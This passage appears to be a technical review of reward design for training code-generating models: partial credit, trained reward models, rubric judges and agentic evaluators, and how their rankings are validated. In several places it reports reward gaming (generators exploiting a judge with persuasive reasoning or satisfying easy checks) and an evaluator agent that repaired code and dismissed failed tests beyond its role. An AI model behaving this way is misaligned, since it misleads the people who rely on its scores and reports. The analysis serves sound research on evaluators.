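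The gain is also much smaller when the generator gets only one attempt, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the binary reward by 1.26 points with one attempt and 3.12 with up to four. A plausible reason is that a nearly correct program is more useful when the generator can repair it.

Reweighting failed for Li and colleagues but worked for Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues fixed their weights before training and did not correct for the number of similar tests, whereas Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, recomputes its weights from each group. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B, but with different training data and benchmarks. The model lost 2.2 points with the plain test pass rate in Li and colleagues' study and gained an average of 3.53 points with VeRPO. These results are consistent if the weighting matters more than the density of the signal,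 but nobody has yet run VeRPO in Li and colleagues' set-up.

### Credit without passing a test

A program can also earn partial credit before it passes any test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, found that about 60% of failures in their benchmark runs produced the wrong output and about 25% produced no output at all. They designed a reward that rises in stages:

| Stage reached | Score |
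|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

Partial credit separates failures that a binary reward treats the same, but it can rank them badly. A program that computes the right answer and lacks only the final print statement scores 0.4, while a one-line program that prints "hello" scores 0.6.

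The evidence for the staged reward is thin. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization and evaluated each version on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid syntax 60% of the time, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one of the 20 problems. Two other versions fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. Sijwali and Saha call the experiment a pilot, and they didn't train a model with a binary reward for comparison, so the results can't show that partial credit caused the improvement.

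The reported average rewards don't fit the staged scheme either. The full reward is 0.6 times the staged score plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program got full marks for security. The reported average before reinforcement learning is 0.40, which implies an average staged score of zero. But if 45% of the programs had valid syntax, the average reward should have been at least 0.45.

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring code without running it can provide a better reward than tests do. The study used diffusion language models, which start from a masked sequence and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The paper's introduction describes the test-based reward as binary, but its appendix defines it as the share of tests passed. The baseline therefore gives partial credit, and the results do not show whether partial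 credit beats a binary reward.

The best replacement was the score from Pylint, which flags undefined names, unused variables and poor style. It raised the results of one model, DiffuCoder, from 53.9 to 67.1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from 14.9 to 15.5 on LiveCodeBench.

The large HumanEval gain is probably weak evidence for the Pylint reward, because a model trained with a reward that checked only whether the output contained any code scored 65.2. Nearly every program earned that reward soon after training began, so it can't have taught the model much. More likely, training on the test pass rate damaged the model, and the other rewards mostly avoided the damage. Ouyang and colleagues also used a single random seed and counted a problem as solved only if all three samples passed.

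Combining the test pass rate with checks for format, syntax, style or similarity lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to between 8.4 and 10.8, but raised Dream-Coder's from 3.6 to between 3.9 and 11.1. During training, the total reward rose mainly because the models learned to satisfy the easy checks, while the test component stayed low.

### Partial credit on repository tasks

All of these experiments used short, self-contained programs. The tests for such a program usually run one algorithm on different inputs, so a program with the wrong algorithm can pass most of them. When tests check separate requirements, as they often do in a repository, the share passed is closer to the share of the work done.

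In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used partial credit when training Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks written by experts. Each repository task's specification lists concrete requirements, each with at least one hidden check. The reward is the share of these checks that pass, but it drops to zero if the change breaks any test of existing behavior. A change that passes 3 of 12 checks and breaks no existing tests scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0. Without this condition, the generator could earn reward for adding new features even if it broke working ones.

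After one pass through the tasks, the model improved on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues ran. The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, from 60.1% to 64.8%. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing repositories, the score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show what a binary reward would have achieved on the same tasks.

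The idea that partial scores carry more meaning here has better support. The untrained model's median failed attempt at a DeepSWE task passed 86% of the target tests, and Mehta and colleagues describe most of these failures as near misses. A typical failed attempt needs finishing, whereas the brute-force grid program, which passes almost the same share of tests, has to be thrown away.

Partial credit carries a different risk when requirements are separate, because the generator may learn to meet only the easy ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes outputs that must satisfy two constraints, each worth half a point. If the model starts out much better at one, partial credit can teach it only that one, while a binary reward can help it learn both faster.

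A small calculation shows where the imbalance comes from. Suppose the generator meets one requirement with probability $p_1 = 0.5$ and the other with $p_2 = 0.01$, independently. The strength of the push on each requirement is the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of meeting it:

| Reward | Slope for requirement $k$ | Easy requirement | Hard requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
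| Half a point each | $p_k(1-p_k)/2$ | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Binary | $p_1p_2(1-p_k)$ | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The push on the hard requirement is the same in both cases, but partial credit adds a push on the easy requirement that is 25 times as strong. Both pushes act on the same weights, so the stronger one can overwhelm the weaker. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also describes cases in which partial credit taught both requirements quickly and a binary reward failed.

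### Ordering the programs that fail

When every program in a group fails, a graded reward still reinforces some of them, so it must rank the programs that need the least repair highest.

Suppose an evaluator read the four grid programs and gave 0.60 to the one with a sound method and a logical error, 0.25 to brute force, 0.20 to the other unsuitable method and 0 to the one that crashes. Their GRPO advantages would be +1.56, −0.06, −0.29 and −1.21. Both this reward and the test pass rate give four different values, so the signal is no denser, but the update now favors the program that is one repair away from correct.

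A model is not guaranteed to produce this order. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with scores from AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model built for code. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scored an average of 2.18 points below VeRPO. With up to four attempts, training collapsed after about 190 steps.

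## How an evaluator produces a holistic score

AceCodeRM-7B, the reward model in that comparison, reads a program and returns a number. Other evaluators first write down what a good program has to do, or install the program and try to use it. These designs differ in the information available to the evaluator and the compute each grade requires. Some evaluators only average a list of yes-or-no verdicts, which doesn't produce a holistic score.

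### A trained reward model

A reward model is a language model that developers have trained to grade outputs. In a common design for code, the model reads the task and the program and answers whether the program is correct. The developer takes the score from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75.

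Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built a reward model of this kind to compare with their own method in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026). They started from Qwen3-32B and gathered 4,696 patches (sets of changes to an existing repository) for 2,000 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks with tests. Qwen3-32B wrote some of the patches and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the others. About half of all the patches passed the tests. They trained the model on these examples for two passes, using 32 H100 GPUs, to answer YES for patches that had passed and NO for the rest. Scoring a new patch then takes one model call and no test environment, so developers need tests only for the training tasks.

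This score estimates how likely a program is to pass, not how close it is to passing. A reward model that predicted outcomes perfectly would give both the repairable grid program and the brute-force one a score near 0, just as a binary reward does. The intermediate scores come from the model's uncertainty, so a more accurate model would tend to give less partial credit.

Current models are far from that point. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict execution results from the code's text alone. Given a source file and a new unit test in Java, Python or Go, the model predicts whether the enlarged test suite will run, whether it will cover more lines, and whether it will catch more deliberately inserted bugs. With a dataset of 22,285 examples, it reached an average F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean no errors. The model grades tests rather than programs,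 but a reward model for programs must also work out what code does without running it.

Some reward models, such as SWE-RM, read the agent's whole trajectory, including its messages, commands and final patch. Raghavendra and colleagues instead showed their evaluators only the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway the verdict. A generator in training could exploit this by learning to write more convincing reasoning.

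### A judge with a rubric

A developer can ask a general-purpose language model to score programs without training it further. *AutoRubric* (2025), a method for training models on problems that combine images and text, rejects this option because such scores are ambiguous. Its judge instead checks a solution for reasoning steps that several correct solutions share, and the reward is the fraction of those steps it finds.

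In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that grading an answer on several weighted criteria gives partial credit, unlike a binary outcome or a single holistic score. They derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The judge model stayed fixed during training and could consult source material that the generator never saw. The trained model earned 71.7% of the normalized reward on held-out rubrics and improved on four reasoning benchmarks not derived from the documents.

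None of this involved code, and the main results compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they can't show that criteria beat a holistic score. A holistic score of 6 out of 10 also gives partial credit, which weakens the argument for criteria on that ground. Criteria do add a stated reason for each point.

Raghavendra and colleagues developed a version for code, which they call agentic rubrics. An agent receives the description of an issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It searches the files, reads the relevant code and writes a list of criteria under four headings:

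- file change, for whether the edits are small, local and sufficient;
- spec alignment, for whether the patch does what the issue asks;
- integrity, for whether it avoids weakening tests or making unrelated changes;
- runtime, for whether the code is likely to behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A separate judge then reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, and gives each criterion a verdict $s_i$ of 0 or 1 without running any code. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

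$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is a checklist pass rate with weights, so it is graded but not holistic.

Access to the repository makes the criteria much more specific. For one issue about how a parser handles comparisons, the agent's criterion required a method named `visit_Compare` in the class `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. Without the repository, the same model's criterion required only that the patch target the code paths for relational operators. A judge can check the specific criterion by looking at the patch. But a correct patch that handles comparisons elsewhere would fail it, much as correct patches failed the pylint test that imported `get_annotation`.

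Writing a rubric cost an average of $0.245 per task, and grading each patch cost $0.003. Having an agent write tests for the same tasks cost $0.499 per task, plus $0.001 for each patch. For 16 patches, the total is $0.293 with a rubric and $0.515 with generated tests. Generated tests become cheaper after about 127 patches per task. A long training run can exceed that number, since 16 rollouts per task and 14 passes through the training set, as in the runs by Li and colleagues, would require 224 gradings per task. These prices exclude the cost of building an environment in which the tests can run.

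#### Criteria compared with a single score

Raghavendra and colleagues tested their rubrics by choosing the best of 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For one baseline, GPT-5 read the issue and the patch and returned a holistic score between 0 and 1. GPT-5 also judged the patches against the rubrics, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the chosen patch passed the official tests. The figures for rubrics written without the repository are calculated from the losses the paper reports.

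| How the patch was chosen | Uses the repository | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | Yes | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Single score from GPT-5 | No | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric written without the repository | No | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Agentic rubric | Yes | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Official tests (upper limit) | Yes | 51.4 | 65.6 |

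The agentic rubric beat the single score by 3.5 and 4.0 points on the two sets of patches, but the agent that wrote the rubric had seen the repository and the judge that gave the single score had not. When neither had access to the repository, the rubric was 0.5 points behind on one set and 2.6 points ahead on the other. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 2.2 points for figures of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator should know the repository, but not whether dividing a judgement into criteria helps.

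#### How well rubric scores match tests

Rubric scores for the Qwen3-32B patches had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the official tests, meaning that a randomly chosen passing patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. The figure appears to pool patches from all tasks, which could make the evaluator look better than it is. An evaluator that gave 0.9 to every patch for an easy task and 0.4 to every patch for a hard one would get a good pooled result, but it could not provide the ranking of rollouts within a group that reinforcement learning depends on.

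Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) at the company Faros AI adapted the method in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* and scored 7,291 patches from fifteen coding systems. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the average AUC within a task was 0.826, which is more relevant to training than Scale's pooled figure of 0.886. The scores perfectly separated passing from failing patches on 27% of these tasks and did no better than chance on 9%. The models, prompts and patches all differ from Scale's, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed to pooling alone.

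A rubric can disagree with the tests for good reason. In a sample of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections to be useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so the 54% is not an independent check.

In one example, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashes because it sends an empty value to later code that expects a renderer. The patch returns a dummy box of zero size in that case. The crash disappears and every test passes, but the library still sends the empty value.

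The other 46% of objections were redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. Known correct fixes also lose points this way. When Gerek and colleagues scored the official fixes for all 500 tasks, the average was 0.814. Only 59 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5.

The rubric also varies each time the agent writes it. When Gerek and colleagues graded the same patches repeatedly against one rubric, a patch's score had a standard deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.081 when they had the agent write the rubric again. A developer who uses rubrics for training should therefore write one per task and grade every rollout in the group against it. Scores from different rubrics are not comparable, but GRPO and RLOO only compare rollouts for the same task, so this does no harm.

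### An agent that runs the repository

The Qwen Team's evaluator for whole repositories also works from a checklist, but it runs the code it grades. It draws up the checklist from the specification, then writes and runs its own tests and tries the program from end to end. The team had to stop it from repairing the generator's code before grading it and from relying on tests already in the repository.

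*The Verification Horizon* describes the evaluator's holistic score as a measure of overall code quality, with a maximum of 10, but gives no formula for it. The same agent reports this score and the checklist pass rate at the end of the same session, so the two are not independent. The agent can use its checklist verdicts as evidence for the holistic score, but it decides how much weight to give each one.

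This evaluator runs the code, which gives it information that neither a reward model nor a rubric judge has, but it needs a whole agent session for every rollout. An agentic rubric needs only one session per task. If a session of the Qwen evaluator cost about as much as writing one of Scale's rubrics, grading 16 rollouts would cost $3.92, compared with $0.29 using a rubric. The evaluator probably costs more than that, because it has to build and test an entire program.

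Grading may also be uneven within a group. As the Qwen Team describes it, the evaluator writes its checklist as part of each evaluation, so two rollouts for the same task could be graded against different checklists. Gerek and colleagues found this kind of variation to be four times as large as the judge's own. Fixing the checklist for each task would remove this source of noise, at least from the pass rate.

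### Why a holistic score may beat an average

The case for a holistic score rests on requirements that all the others depend on. Suppose the specification describes a command-line tool that reads bank statements and prints monthly totals. Nine of the ten checklist items cover features such as reading dates, sorting entries and rounding amounts, and the tenth is that the command starts. Program A has good code for all nine features, but the command crashes immediately because the main file imports a module that does not exist. The evaluator passed all nine features because it checked them by reading the code or calling functions one at a time. Program B starts and handles six of the nine features correctly.

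| Score | Program A (does not start) | Program B (three features fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist pass rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Weighted average, starting counts three times | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weighted average, starting counts 81 times | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Pass rate, but 0 if the command does not start | 0 | 0.70 |
| Holistic score (invented) | 0.10 | 0.65 |

If these two programs formed a group, the checklist pass rate would give A a GRPO advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so training would push the generator towards A, the program that nobody can use. Giving the tenth item three times the weight of the others, the largest ratio that Scale's rubrics allow, would only tie the two programs. The item would need 81 times the weight of any other to bring A's score down to 0.10. B would then score 0.97 despite its three failures, because the remaining features would hardly count.

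An average adds up contributions, but the value of a feature here depends on whether the program starts. A developer can add a condition to the formula to capture this, as in the fourth row. Mehta and colleagues did this by setting the reward to zero for any change that broke an existing test. But the developer has to foresee each condition. If the tool printed correct totals and then deleted the bank statements, a checklist might have no item for the deletion, while an evaluator giving a holistic score could still lower the grade.

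The average for program A is wrong partly because the evaluator examined the program's parts in isolation. If it had tested every feature by running the command, all ten items would have failed and the checklist pass rate would have been 0.

Gerek and colleagues found a real case of this in Astropy, an astronomy library. A patch added the requested handling of byte strings but also put a badly formed line into another method, so the module failed on import. The rubric judge, which could not run code, gave the patch 0.943.

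A holistic score doesn't prevent such mistakes by itself. The Qwen evaluator gave inflated scores to repositories with import errors until the team told it to test programs end to end. Only two of the five versions of its instructions produced a holistic score that followed the test results more closely than the checklist pass rate did.

#### The case against a single number

A single holistic score is harder to audit than a rubric score. When a patch scores 0.75 on a rubric, a developer can see which criteria it failed and how much each one lowered the score, and can overrule a bad verdict. Gerek and colleagues found errors in their own judge this way. On one Django task, four patches made the same effective change to a setting and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24, and the individual verdicts showed where the judge had been inconsistent. If a holistic evaluator gave three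 such patches 8 and the fourth 2, the developer would have only its written explanation, which may not be what produced the number.

The weights in a holistic score are also hidden, and they may change from one program to the next. The table above doesn't show how much of program A's low score is due to the crash, or whether the evaluator would penalize another program equally for the same fault. A developer could test this by adding a single defect to a copy of a repository and comparing the two scores, but it would take many copies to learn how the evaluator weighs different faults.

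Visible weights may still be wrong. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, an agent set them and no person reviewed them. But visible weights make a mistake easier to find and correct, which matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation because any consistent error will recur across the thousands of programs a generator samples.

Holistic scores can also be too coarse. Gerek and colleagues cite a study in which judges that scored each program separately often gave tied scores, and ties within a group provide no signal. Longer rubrics allow finer distinctions. In their blog post *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), Raghavendra and colleagues note that a list of 22 criteria can separate a patch that meets 18 from one that meets 15, while both might get the same score on a list of five.

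### Qualities that tests usually omit

Graded evaluators can score qualities that developers rarely write tests for. A login function that pastes the user's input directly into a database query may pass every functional test and still let an attacker read the whole database. A program can also be correct but so tangled that it is hard to change safely.

*Themis: Training Robust Multilingual Code Reward Models for Flexible Multi-Criteria Scoring* (2026), which is unrelated to the test-generation system of the same name by Ye, Liu and colleagues, includes a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark covers five criteria: functional correctness, execution efficiency, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. It combines 13 datasets of paired programs in eight languages, from C to Ruby, with one program in each pair better on a given criterion. The existing datasets it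 draws on contain little data for most combinations of language and criterion, especially for criteria other than correctness, so evaluators are hardest to check on the qualities where tests help least.

Pairs are useful because people can often tell which of two programs is more readable even when they can't put a number on either. Reward models usually learn from pairs by producing a score for each program and treating the difference as a prediction:

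$$P(A \text{ better than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If program A scores 2 and program B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is better is 73%, the same as if they scored 7 and 6. Only the difference between scores affects this prediction, so a score is not the probability that a program is good, and no particular value means "acceptable". This causes no trouble in reinforcement learning, where subtracting the group's average removes any constant added to every score. But it makes the score awkward for rejection sampling, which needs a cutoff that works across tasks.

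Efficiency is the easiest of these qualities to measure by other means, because a developer can time a program or record its memory use. Automatic scanners can also detect some security faults. Readability and design depend much more on judgement. Scale's file-change criteria cover one aspect of design, whether a patch edits only what it needs to. *The Verification Horizon* lists as future work the wider problem of bug fixes that pass the tests but suppress the symptom without repairing the root cause.

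The Qwen Team's judge for web pages scores each item on a checklist from 0 to 10. The checklists average 25.9 items. Only 37.7% of the items concern functional behavior, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

A criterion helps training only if programs in the same group get different scores on it. In Sijwali and Saha's pilot, every program got the same security score, so that score had no effect on the advantages.

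Combining the criteria into one score can rank a program that fails above one that works. Suppose an evaluator scores each of the five Themis criteria from 0 to 1 and takes the average. A fast, tidy and secure program that returns wrong answers could get 0 for correctness and 1 for everything else, which averages 0.80. A correct program with 0.7 on each of the other four criteria would average 0.76 and rank below it.

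## Measuring whether the evaluator ranks programs correctly

An evaluator that ranks a broken program above a working one trains the generator in the wrong direction, and developers can't detect the mistake from the score alone. To find such mistakes, they collect programs that already have a reference measure of quality, usually a test result or a human judgement, and check whether the evaluator's ranking matches the reference ranking.

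### Five measures of agreement

*The Verification Horizon* uses five measures for this. Suppose four programs for one task have known test scores, and two evaluators, X and Y, grade each program out of 10:

| Program | Test score | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 0.6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 4 |

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks for which the evaluator's top-scoring program also has the best test score. On this task, Y picks the right program, but X picks B. Regret is the best test score available minus the test score of the chosen program. X's regret is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and Y's is 0.

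Kendall's tau uses every program. A pair of programs with different test scores counts as +1 if the evaluator and the tests order it the same way, −1 if they order it oppositely, and 0 if the evaluator gives both programs the same score. Tau is the average over these pairs. Four programs make six pairs. X reverses only A and B, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Y puts B below both C and D, so its tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The share of pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half, is (1 + τ)/2, which gives 83% for X and 67% for Y.

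Pearson's r measures how closely the evaluator's scores $y_i$ follow a rising straight line when plotted against the test scores $x_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's rho applies the same formula to the programs' ranks instead of their scores, so only the order matters.

| Measure | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
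|---|---|---|
| Picks the best program | No | Yes |
| Regret | 0.3 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pearson's r | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Y is better for a developer who keeps only the top program for each task, but X is better for reinforcement learning because every score affects the update. Y's scores would give B, the second-best program, a GRPO advantage of −0.99, lower than the −0.55 they would give D, which is nearly useless. X's scores overrate B but would give all four programs advantages with the same signs as the test scores would.

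Pearson's r has a direct meaning under GRPO. The algorithm also subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so r within a group of $N$ programs is an average product of two advantages, one from the test scores and one from the evaluator:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i^{\text{test}} A_i^{\text{eval}}$$

At r = 1, the evaluator would produce exactly the same update as the test scores, but only if r is computed over programs for a single task rather than across many tasks.

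### The Qwen validation on whole repositories

The Qwen Team validated its evaluator on NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 tasks in which a model writes a complete repository from a plain-language description. The team collected programs from six model families, including Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6, and ran the benchmark's tests on them. For each task it kept up to four programs, chosen to make the test scores as varied as possible. It calculated correlations within each task and averaged them across tasks, which is the right procedure for a training reward.

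The first set of instructions told the evaluator to write a checklist, verify each item by reviewing the code, and report its scores. Five revisions followed, and each of the first four responded to a failure that the team had seen:

- The evaluator often read the code without running anything, and passed programs that looked plausible but were wrong. Version 1 addressed this.
- Its tests then covered single functions, so a repository with import errors or conflicting dependencies could still score well. Version 2 added end-to-end checks.
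- The evaluator sometimes stepped out of its role. Besides repairing bugs before grading and running the repository's own tests, it dismissed failed tests by arguing that the generator's different behavior was acceptable. Version 3 set firmer boundaries.
- It read large parts of the codebase when the entry points and interfaces would have been enough, which used up its context. Version 4 limited the reading.

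Version 5 added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules. The table shows how closely each version's holistic score agreed with the tests. The evaluator model was Qwen-Plus throughout.

| Instructions | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| Version 2 | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| Version 3 | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| Version 4 | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
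| Version 5 | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

All five versions did much better than chance, since a random choice among four programs would be right 25% of the time. The team adopted version 4, which has the highest best-of-N accuracy and tau. Regret did not improve, at 0.086 for version 1 and 0.089 for version 4, because the later instructions led to fewer but larger mistakes. The average loss per wrong pick, which is regret divided by the share of wrong picks, rose from about 0.20 to 0.27 of the full test score.

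*The Verification Horizon* concludes from version 5 that overly detailed rules overwhelm the evaluator. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points from version 4 to version 5, but with about 100 tasks, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. Tau hardly changed. Some evaluation sessions also ended without a readable report, so each version's figures cover a slightly different set of fewer than 360 programs.

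The team also chose the best version using the same tasks it reported results on, so some of version 4's lead could be luck that would not carry over to new tasks.

#### Four evaluator models

With version 4 fixed, the team compared four models in the role of evaluator:

| Evaluator model | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 |
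| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 |

Claude Opus 4.7 ordered about 79% of pairs the same way as the tests, compared with 71% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gerek and colleagues found a similar figure for rubrics, a within-task AUC of 0.826, which covers only pairs of one passing and one failing patch. The choice of model affected tau more than any rewriting of the instructions did.

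Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most stable results across repeated runs. Qwen 3.7 Plus sometimes matched Claude's best-of-N accuracy, but its results varied by about 10 points in either direction, far more than the 3.1 points separating the two models in the table. Qwen 3.6 Plus with version 4 seems to appear in both tables, since the team cites the same model for the earlier experiments. Its best-of-N accuracy is 67.4% in one and 62.6% in the other, a difference of 4.8 points, which is about half the improvement from version 1 to version 4.

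The results also lack a useful baseline. The programs came from models of very different strength, so a developer could score fairly well by always choosing the strongest model's program, without reading any code. An evaluator that recognized that model's style would score the same. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 70.4% reflects judgement of the individual program.

### The holistic score against the checklist pass rate

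The recommendation to use holistic scores as the primary reward rests on a comparison from the same experiments. *The Verification Horizon* states that the holistic score correlates far better with the tests than the checklist pass rate does, using the sign "≫" (much greater than). Its own figures don't support that claim. In the table below, the top five rows come from the comparison of instructions and the bottom four from the comparison of models.

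| Evaluator | Pearson, holistic | Pearson, checklist | Spearman, holistic | Spearman, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, version 1 | 0.489 | 0.503 | 0.448 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-Plus, version 2 | 0.525 | 0.623 | 0.490 | 0.589 |
| Qwen-Plus, version 3 | 0.556 | 0.599 | 0.564 | 0.597 |
| Qwen-Plus, version 4 | 0.598 | 0.562 | 0.578 | 0.529 |
| Qwen-Plus, version 5 | 0.541 | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.455 |
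| Claude Opus 4.7, version 4 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.659 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, version 4 | 0.675 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, version 4 | 0.596 | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.558 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, version 4 | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.493 | 0.461 |

The checklist pass rate correlates better with the tests in the first three rows, and the holistic score correlates better in the other six. The largest difference is in version 2, where the checklist leads by nearly 0.10 on both Pearson's r and Spearman's rho. The holistic score's leads range from 0.01 to 0.05 on r and from 0.01 to 0.07 on rho.

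For Qwen-Plus, the checklist pass rate under version 2 had the highest correlation of any kind, at 0.623. The holistic score peaked at 0.598 under version 4. Based on these five rows alone, a developer who wanted the score closest to the tests would choose the checklist pass rate with the older version 2 instructions.

The changes between versions may explain why the order flipped. When version 2 made the evaluator test programs end to end, the checklist's Pearson correlation rose by 0.12 and the holistic score's by only 0.04. This fits the earlier example of the command-line tool that would not start, since end-to-end checks would have lowered its checklist pass rate to 0. Version 4 then added an instruction to read less code, and the holistic score's correlation rose by 0.042 while the checklist's fell by 0.037. The holistic score's lead under version 4 therefore comes almost as much from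 the checklist getting worse as from its own improvement. Perhaps the evaluator verified individual items less carefully while its overall impression improved.

The choice of version 4 also favored the holistic score, because the team compared the versions on best-of-N accuracy, regret and tau, all calculated from holistic scores. The team did not report these metrics for the checklist pass rate or look for the instructions that suit the pass rate best. As a result, only the holistic score was tuned for the comparison of four models.

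The holistic score led for all four models on both correlations, so its advantage under version 4 is probably real, but it may be very small. In the apparent repeat with Qwen 3.6 Plus, its lead on Pearson's r fell from 0.036 to 0.012. These correlations come from at most four programs per task, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking of four lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.8. The team gives no margins of error. These results suggest that the two scores correlate with the test results about equally well, and that which one does better depends on the instructions.

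### When the tests are the reference

All these figures treat the test results as correct, though *The Verification Horizon* calls the tests an approximate ground truth. The Qwen Team turned to an evaluator because it doubts that prepared tests can cover an open-ended specification, so the evaluator should be right in some of the cases where it disagrees with the tests.

Suppose the tests order 85% of program pairs as the user would. Evaluator P orders 90% of pairs as the user would, and its errors are independent of the tests' errors. It agrees with the tests when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of pairs. Evaluator Q copies the tests' order 90% of the time, including their mistakes.

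| | Evaluator P | Evaluator Q |
|---|---|---|
| Orders pairs as the user would | 90% | 78% |
| Orders pairs as the tests do | 78% | 90% |
| Kendall's tau against the tests | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Based on this validation, we would choose Q, although P is the better judge of what the user wants. Even a perfect evaluator would reach a tau of only 0.70. P's tau of 0.56 is close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.579, and we can't tell from a tau of that size how many of the disagreements were the evaluator's errors.

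The tests are an awkward reference for comparing the holistic score with the checklist. If a repository's test score is the share of tests it passes, as the fractional values suggest, the reference weights every test equally. The holistic score is meant to avoid that equal weighting. A program that passes 199 of 200 tests but fails the one that checks whether it deletes the user's files would have a test score of 0.995, and an evaluator that sensibly gave it a 2 out of 10 would lose ranking accuracy. A holistic score could therefore reflect program quality more faithfully than the checklist pass rate and still correlate less well with the tests, so the experiments can't detect that advantage.

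Agreement with tests is still worth measuring, because an evaluator whose rankings agreed with a reasonable test suite no better than chance would be useless, and the result rules that out. Beyond a moderate level, though, a higher tau may mean that the evaluator judges programs better or just that it imitates the tests more closely.

Developers can narrow the uncertainty by screening the tests first. For its bug-repair tasks, the Qwen Team built a judge that explores the repository and decides whether the tests match the instructions. Its best F1 score against human labels was 0.81 on that question, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 on whether the instructions were clear. Checking tests is therefore hard too. The team does not report applying this judge to the NL2Repo tests. Developers can also inspect the disagreements one at a time, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with patches that passed the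 tests but scored poorly on the rubric.

### Checks against people

Human judgements avoid this circularity, because people can react to faults that nobody wrote a test for. The Qwen Team has such a check for web pages, though not for whole repositories. Its judge read the source code and screenshots of pages by eight models on 671 tasks and scored them against checklists. The team compared the results with human annotations:

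| Judge model | Instructions | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Battle agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
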